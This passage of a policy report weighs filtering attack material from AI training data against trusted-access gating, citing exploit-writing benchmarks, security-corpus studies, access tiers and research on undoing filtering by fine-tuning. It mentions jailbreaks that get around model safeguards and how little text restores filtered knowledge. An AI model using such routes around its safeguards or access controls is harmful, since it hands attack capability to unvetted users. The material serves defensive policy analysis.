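| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

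Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 and twice as often as Opus 4.8. It also wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic had not trained it for these tasks and thinks the ability probably came from general improvement. That is plausible, because finding a flaw mostly requires reading code closely and noticing what the programmer overlooked. A model that gets better at writing and correcting software will also get better at finding flaws, whether or not its developer wants it to.

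Opus 5 was much further behind Mythos 5 in writing exploits. The OSS-Fuzz counts of 4 and 13 are small enough that luck could explain much of the difference, but the Firefox gap of 131 to 221 is harder to explain that way. Exploit writing is a more specialized skill than finding flaws, so it may be the part of hacking that depends most on practice.

Another explanation is that a small difference in reliability adds up over the many steps of an exploit. Suppose that writing one takes ten steps and a single failure ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will finish 82 percent of its exploits. At 93 percent per step, a model will finish only 48 percent, even though the two look almost equally good on the first step. Real attempts are messier, but a slightly weaker model could produce a pattern much like the Firefox one without any difference in cyber training.

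Anthropic's other results don't settle which explanation is right. Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many general tests and sometimes beats it, so it looks more likely that Opus 5 has a specific weakness in exploits. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 the stronger model on risks from chemical and biological weapons, so its lead extends beyond hacking.

For a controlled comparison, Anthropic would have to take two copies of one model and train only one of them on security tasks. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are separate models, and their training may differ in many ways. Opus 5 may also still have had some relevant practice, even though deliberate practice was left out, because ordinary coding work includes finding out why a program crashes, which is how the work on many exploits begins.

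Missing attack practice also made little difference in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, where the institute judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5. The institute builds these networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an intruder gains more from patiently finding what the administrators neglected than from inventing new exploits.

### Adding security text instead

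Other developers have done the opposite, giving a model more security text and testing whether it gets better at defensive work. RedSage's developers used their classifier to collect about 13 million web documents, or 11.7 billion tokens. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) started from a much smaller collection of 65 million tokens, which included records of known flaws, the MITRE catalogue, rules for detecting intruders, small tests that imitate attack techniques, and official guidance on defense. The researchers used a language model to rewrite this material as textbook chapters, paraphrases, explanations, and questions with answers, expanding it to more than 900 million tokens.

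Both teams adapted versions of Qwen3-8B, a general open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Ovadia and colleagues compared the models on 13 security tests. On average, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6 percent, RedSage 56.5 and the better version of MiST 62.4. Scores improved most on a test of recognizing which attack technique a passage describes, where Qwen3-8B scored 9.4 percent, RedSage 51.6 and MiST 60.2.

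These totals mix the effects of several training stages. To isolate one of them, Ovadia and colleagues trained a version of MiST without the rewritten security text but with the same later training in answering questions, which included many conversations about security. This version averaged 57.6 percent, so the security text added 4.8 points. Because the comparison is matched, it shows that training on more security text helped a small model even when its later training also covered security.

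The extra text raised the model's score by 15.7 points on recognizing attack techniques but lowered it by 1.5 points on a general quiz about computer security. On a test of telling a flawed piece of code from its patched version, the score rose from 2.9 to 14.0 percent. Even the improved model did worse than guessing, because a model has to judge both versions correctly to score, and flipping a coin for each would get 25 percent.

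The high scores for recognizing techniques deserve some caution too, because many of the test questions come from the same public sources as the training text, including the MITRE catalogue. Ovadia and colleagues removed flaw records that appeared in the tests and any training text that shared 13 consecutive words with a question, but they acknowledge that paraphrases could remain. They also did not test the jobs in which defenders most need to know about attacks, such as reading logs and sorting real alarms from false ones.

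Ovadia and colleagues trained a model on about 2.4 billion tokens of security text without rewriting it. The resulting model outperformed Qwen3-8B but did worse than MiST on nearly every test, even though MiST was trained on less than half as much text. How developers present the text evidently matters, as well as how much they use.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of attack text, because MiST's collection combined attacks with defenses. A single record of a flaw may describe how to exploit it, how serious it is and how to fix it. When Ovadia and colleagues selected security blog posts, however, they preferred concrete accounts of threats, incidents and attackers' behavior to "high-level or purely defensive commentary", a choice that bears directly on "offense informs defense". They used a language model to score each post for its relevance to real threats and for whether it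 was in English, which cut the number of posts from 7,916 to 2,995.

Their reasoning resembles the early editors' case for the CIS Controls. But the blog posts were a small part of the collection, and Ovadia and colleagues didn't train a version on the posts they had rejected, so their scores can't show whether their choice of posts made MiST better at defense.

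## What does each position imply for removing attack material from training data?

People who disagree about how much human defenders should know about attacks tend to disagree about what AI developers should do with attack text. But a view about human defenders isn't enough to choose a policy for models, because each of the three obvious policies also depends on assumptions about attackers, filters and customers.

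### Three policies and what they assume

Someone who thinks defenders must know attacks in detail will want the developer to keep the attack text and control how people use the model. This position assumes that the model gets much of its useful attack knowledge from pretraining. If defenders could get the same work from the model by giving it a manual, they would lose little if the developer removed the text. The position also assumes that refusals and identity checks stop most attackers without stopping many defenders, and that nobody can steal the model.

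Someone who thinks security depends mostly on hygiene may be content to remove exploit detail, since defenders would lose little. But removal is worthwhile only if it also makes attacks harder, and Opus 5's skill at finding flaws suggests that a model can become useful to attackers just by getting better at programming. The developer also needs a filter that can distinguish exploit detail from the surrounding text.

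Someone who thinks a few experts can study attacks for everyone will want two models: a general one trained without attack text and a restricted one trained with it. Experts would use the restricted model and pass on patches, secure settings and detection rules, much as CIS passes on safeguards. This works only if other people can use those results without understanding the attacks, and if the developer can recognize an expert and afford both models.

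### Five documents

The table applies each policy to five documents that a developer might find in its training data.

| Document | Keep everything, control use | Remove exploit detail | Train two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A CIS safeguard on isolating backups | Keep | Keep | Both models get it |
| The MITRE catalogue's page on password spraying | Keep | Keep | Restricted model only |
| An incident report that quotes the intruder's commands | Keep | Keep the report, cut the commands | General model gets the report without the commands |
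| An advisory that explains what caused a flaw | Keep | Keep, unless the model could turn it into an exploit | General model gets the fix, restricted model also gets the cause |
| A repository of working exploits | Keep | Remove | Restricted model only |

All three policies keep the safeguard. Two exclude the repository from the general model's training data, and only someone who trusts the developer's controls would leave it in. Some developers do include such material. For example, the hand-picked part of the training data for the security model *RedSage* includes hacking tutorials and sample attack code.

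The other three documents are harder to decide on. The MITRE page describes how attackers use a technique but also lists ways to prevent and detect it, which CIS used to match its safeguards to attacks. A developer who withholds the page from the general model also withholds this defensive information. An analyst at a small firm would then have to apply for the restricted model or rely on detection rules that someone else wrote.

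Administrators also use many of the commands in the incident report. More than half of the text in *RedSage*'s hand-picked collection documents ordinary command-line tools, and any model that helps administrators will need to learn from such documentation. If developers cut the commands from incident reports, the model would still learn them from that documentation, but it would not learn what they look like during a break-in, knowledge that is mainly useful to defenders.

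A security advisory may be too short to separate what helps defenders from what helps attackers. The entries *RedSage* takes from the US government's vulnerability database average 310 tokens. A programmer who reads that a program doesn't check the length of a name learns what to fix, and an attacker learns what to target from the same sentence. A person might then need days to write the exploit, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write one for a Windows flaw that was already public. For a model that strong, a description of a flaw is nearly as useful as the exploit. Removing only exploit code from the training data will therefore not limit such a model much, and removing advisories as well takes away information that programmers need to repair their software.

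### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how much defensive text a filter might remove. *RedSage* used a classifier to search about 24.5 billion web documents, and it picked out about 125 million, or 0.51 percent, as being about security. Suppose all of those are about security. The remaining figures are invented. Suppose 25 million contain attack material that a model developer wants to remove, and the other 100 million are defensive. The developer can make the filter more or less strict.

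| Setting | Attack documents caught | Defensive documents wrongly flagged | Attack documents left in | Defensive documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 7.5 million | 1 million |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Strict | 99% | 30% | 250,000 | 30 million |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one removes another 5 million attack documents and 4 million defensive ones. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one removes only 2.25 million more attack documents but another 25 million defensive ones, or about 11 for each attack document. A developer who believes in hygiene would probably stop at the middle setting, because the strict one removes a lot of the advice that most defenders rely on.

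Counting documents can mislead, though, because the same information often appears in many places on the web. If ten documents describe the same exploit and the middle setting has a 90 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 65 percent, assuming the filter's mistakes are independent. The filter would almost never remove every copy of defensive advice that appears in ten documents. On these assumptions, it would do defenders little harm but would often fail to remove a well-known exploit completely, although the model might not learn much from a single copy.

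In practice, a filter's mistakes are correlated. A filter that confuses hardening advice with attack text, as the models in the student competition seem to have done, will do so repeatedly. It might then remove most of the advice on one subject even if its overall false-alarm rate is low.

The false-alarm rate for ordinary web pages matters too. If the filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other 24.4 billion documents, it would discard about 24 million of them, slightly more than the attack documents it caught at the middle setting. Losing them would hardly affect a general model, but the example shows why a classifier can perform worse on the web than its test results suggest. The published accuracy of *RedSage*'s classifier implies that roughly a sixth of its test documents were about security, compared with perhaps one in 200 on the web. Because the web has a higher proportion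 of non-security documents, a larger share of the documents the classifier selected were probably false alarms there than in the test.

A developer with an imperfect classifier can make it stricter and accept more false alarms. Rathi and Radford found that this could make filtering highly effective, given enough computing power for pretraining. But they were removing medical text and trying to keep biology. A developer filtering attack text has to worry more about false alarms, because many would be documents that defenders need.

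### How far models resemble people

Ranum objected to hacking courses largely because they take time that students could spend learning to design secure systems. This is the best argument against teaching people to attack, but it gives almost no reason to filter the training data of most commercial models. If security text of every kind is about half a percent of the web, leaving out the attack material saves very little computing power, and a large model can learn about exploits and secure design in the same training run. The objection applies more to small models, which have less capacity to learn both.

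The argument for hacking courses doesn't apply directly to pretraining data either. SANS students spend most of their time carrying out attacks, so the closest equivalent for a model is training on cyber tasks. A developer persuaded by that argument should care more about this training than about whether the pretraining data includes a repository of exploits.

A model can also help far more people than a person can. A graduate of an attack course adds at most one potential attacker and usually works for one employer, who can check references and notice misconduct. A model with the same skills can work for thousands of customers in the same hour, some of whom may be criminals, and releasing it helps every attacker who can get past its refusals. This difference in scale is the strongest reason to treat models differently, and it didn't arise in the old argument about training people. It also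 increases the benefits, because the same model can help thousands of companies that could never hire a penetration tester.

A capable model may also work out or look up what the developer removed, which weakens both the case for filtering and the complaint that filtering harms defenders. The delay can hurt defenders more, because an attacker can usually choose when to strike and wait while the model does its research, but a company with an intruder in its network may not have time. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor what it looks up, and a request for a particular exploit is easier to notice than knowledge already inside the model.

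Filtering should therefore matter most for models that are too weak to work out an attack themselves but strong enough to use a description of one. By late 2026 the leading models can probably work out many kinds of attack themselves, while smaller models that anyone can download may not be able to.

### What laboratories say about filtering

Developers have published little about attack text in their pretraining data. Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as a safety measure, but the documents describing it tend to be vague or to concern other dangers. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates, but its account of the training data doesn't mention attack text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes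 an Anthropic experiment that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work content, and leaves detection of "individual harms" for later.

The closest thing to official guidance is also general. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an expert review of AI risks, uses computer security to illustrate why filtering is difficult, since models that program well are very valuable but people could also use them for attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors, and that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Attack text is hard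 to filter on both counts, because it overlaps with ordinary programming and because the same exploit serves a different purpose in an incident report than on a criminal forum.

### Trusted access

The laboratories have said much more about who may use their models. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and reserves Mythos 5 for approved organizations, but Axios reports that the two are the same underlying model. When a customer asks Fable 5 for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, its safeguards pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifts some of those safeguards for Mythos 5. Anthropic has therefore kept the knowledge in both and controlled its use, although the arrangement resembles the two-model policy from the outside.

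According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80 percent of known vulnerabilities in real open-source programs from a general description of each, but only 1 percent with its safeguards on. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would block some harmless requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, but CyberScoop notes that researchers have consistently found ways around the safeguards on older models. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would gain access to the abilities of the restricted model.

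Verified defenders can apply for fewer restrictions. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from limiting what its models could do toward checking who used them. OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak. Anthropic expanded its program to three tiers in October. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

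| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
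| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking patches | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations |

These tiers divide defensive work roughly by how much attack knowledge it needs. Customers can use Anthropic's general models to patch known flaws or sort through security alerts without approval. People who investigate break-ins need the lowest tier, and people who write exploits need a higher one.

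OpenAI trains separate models for the Red tier, but they seem to differ from the general ones more in willingness than in knowledge. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, built from its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, the cyber model completed 95.0 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the general model, or 2.0 percent with Blue access. The difference in skill was much smaller and did not always favor the cyber model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding serious new flaws, while the general model did better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and on ExploitBench under its standard limits. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI first released the next version, GPT-6 Cyber,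 to only a small number of approved customers.

Developers can also give people the results of attack knowledge without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service that runs on Mythos 5. Business customers submit their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit. This is the nearest equivalent to what CIS does, with a model in place of the specialists. It suits patching better than incident response, where the questions are hard to predict.

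Opus 5's safeguards separate attack from defense by the kind of task. Anthropic lets every customer use the model to look for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers. The distinction is sensible because defenders usually have the source code for software they wrote. Filtering the training data could not make this distinction, because the model uses much the same knowledge for both searches.

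### Branching one model into two

A customer who got around a general model's safeguards would gain much less if the model had never learned the attack material. Roland and colleagues describe a method called branching for making such a model. The developer trains a base model on filtered text, then trains a copy of it further on the withheld material. Most customers would use the filtered model, and approved specialists would use the copy.

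Branching takes less computing power than training each model from the beginning. In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, five separately filtered models required five times as much computing power as one. But with branching, the developer still has to run several models, some of which may have few users. The modular method that Roland and colleagues propose avoids this because the developer runs a single model and switches on the sensitive modules only for approved customers. They compare this to the security principle of least privilege. But they warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

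Other researchers start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving dangerous knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can remove, so that authorized users get the full version and the public gets a reduced one. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes adding a private module that runs only after a separate system confirms the user's authorization, so that no wording of the request can switch it on. By the paper's own account, this doesn't erase what the public part of the model has already learned. If the base model was trained on thousands of exploits, locking the new module restricts access only to the knowledge that module added.

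The case for branching is strongest when few people need the withheld knowledge. That may be true of some dangerous biology, but less so of security. Analysts need technique descriptions to read logs, and programmers need to know what caused a flaw to fix it properly. In April, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic sets no default limit on how many people in an organization can use Defense Access. A developer could branch off only exploit detail, which far fewer people need, and leave technique descriptions in the general model. That would be more practical, but strong models could still work out many exploits from the descriptions.

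### Who qualifies, and how quickly

Any form of trusted access depends on deciding whom to trust. A testing firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can offer proof such as a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. Without such proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. The firm must also confirm that it has controls such as background checks. These rules will keep out many criminals, but they favor established firms. A talented researcher working alone can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover exploit development.

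A defender with little expertise, such as a town's water utility, may easily qualify for access to a model but have nobody who knows what to ask it. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a pilot that combines access with training for state and local governments, partly focused on water systems. Such organizations need basic security practices first, so training may help them more than a wider choice of models would.

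Identity checks also can't show what someone intends. A dishonest employee of an approved company would pass them, and so would a criminal who had taken over an employee's account. That is partly why Anthropic keeps records of what most approved customers do, and why OpenAI requires individuals to log in with a physical security key.

Delay matters most during an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although Red Team reviews were taking longer in late 2026. On many plans, an administrator must then turn on the access. Two days is quick for a background review, but Hugging Face reconstructed its intrusion in hours. A company that applied after finding an intruder might have to finish the investigation without the model. It can avoid this by applying in advance, but companies that neglect backups will probably neglect this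 too. Even approved users may still get refusals, so they should test the model on old incidents beforehand.

### Models that nobody can gate

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, so a developer who releases one trained on attack text can't control how that knowledge is used. The developer can either filter out the text or keep the model trained on it private. Other open models will still contain the material, and the NCSC has already seen attackers using cheap open models. Restricting the best commercial models therefore denies attackers only the advantage those models have over open ones, which may be large but lasts only until the open models catch up.

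The effect of filtering may not last long in an open model either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much text it takes to undo filtering, again using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, then trained the finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion parameters, this took roughly 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

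They then tried making the model worse at medicine during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model less likely to predict the removed medical documents. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the advantage over filtering alone grew with each increase in model size. These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, probably because a model can pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it can answer hard questions.

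The two million tokens needed would be easy to find in computer security, since *RedSage*'s hand-picked collection alone contains about 150 million, all from public sources. The treatment also made the 1-billion-parameter model somewhat worse at biology questions than a model whose training data Glarou and Jaggi had only filtered. Biology was the subject closest to the one they were suppressing, so a developer who suppressed exploits might see a similar loss in defense, the closest subject to exploits.
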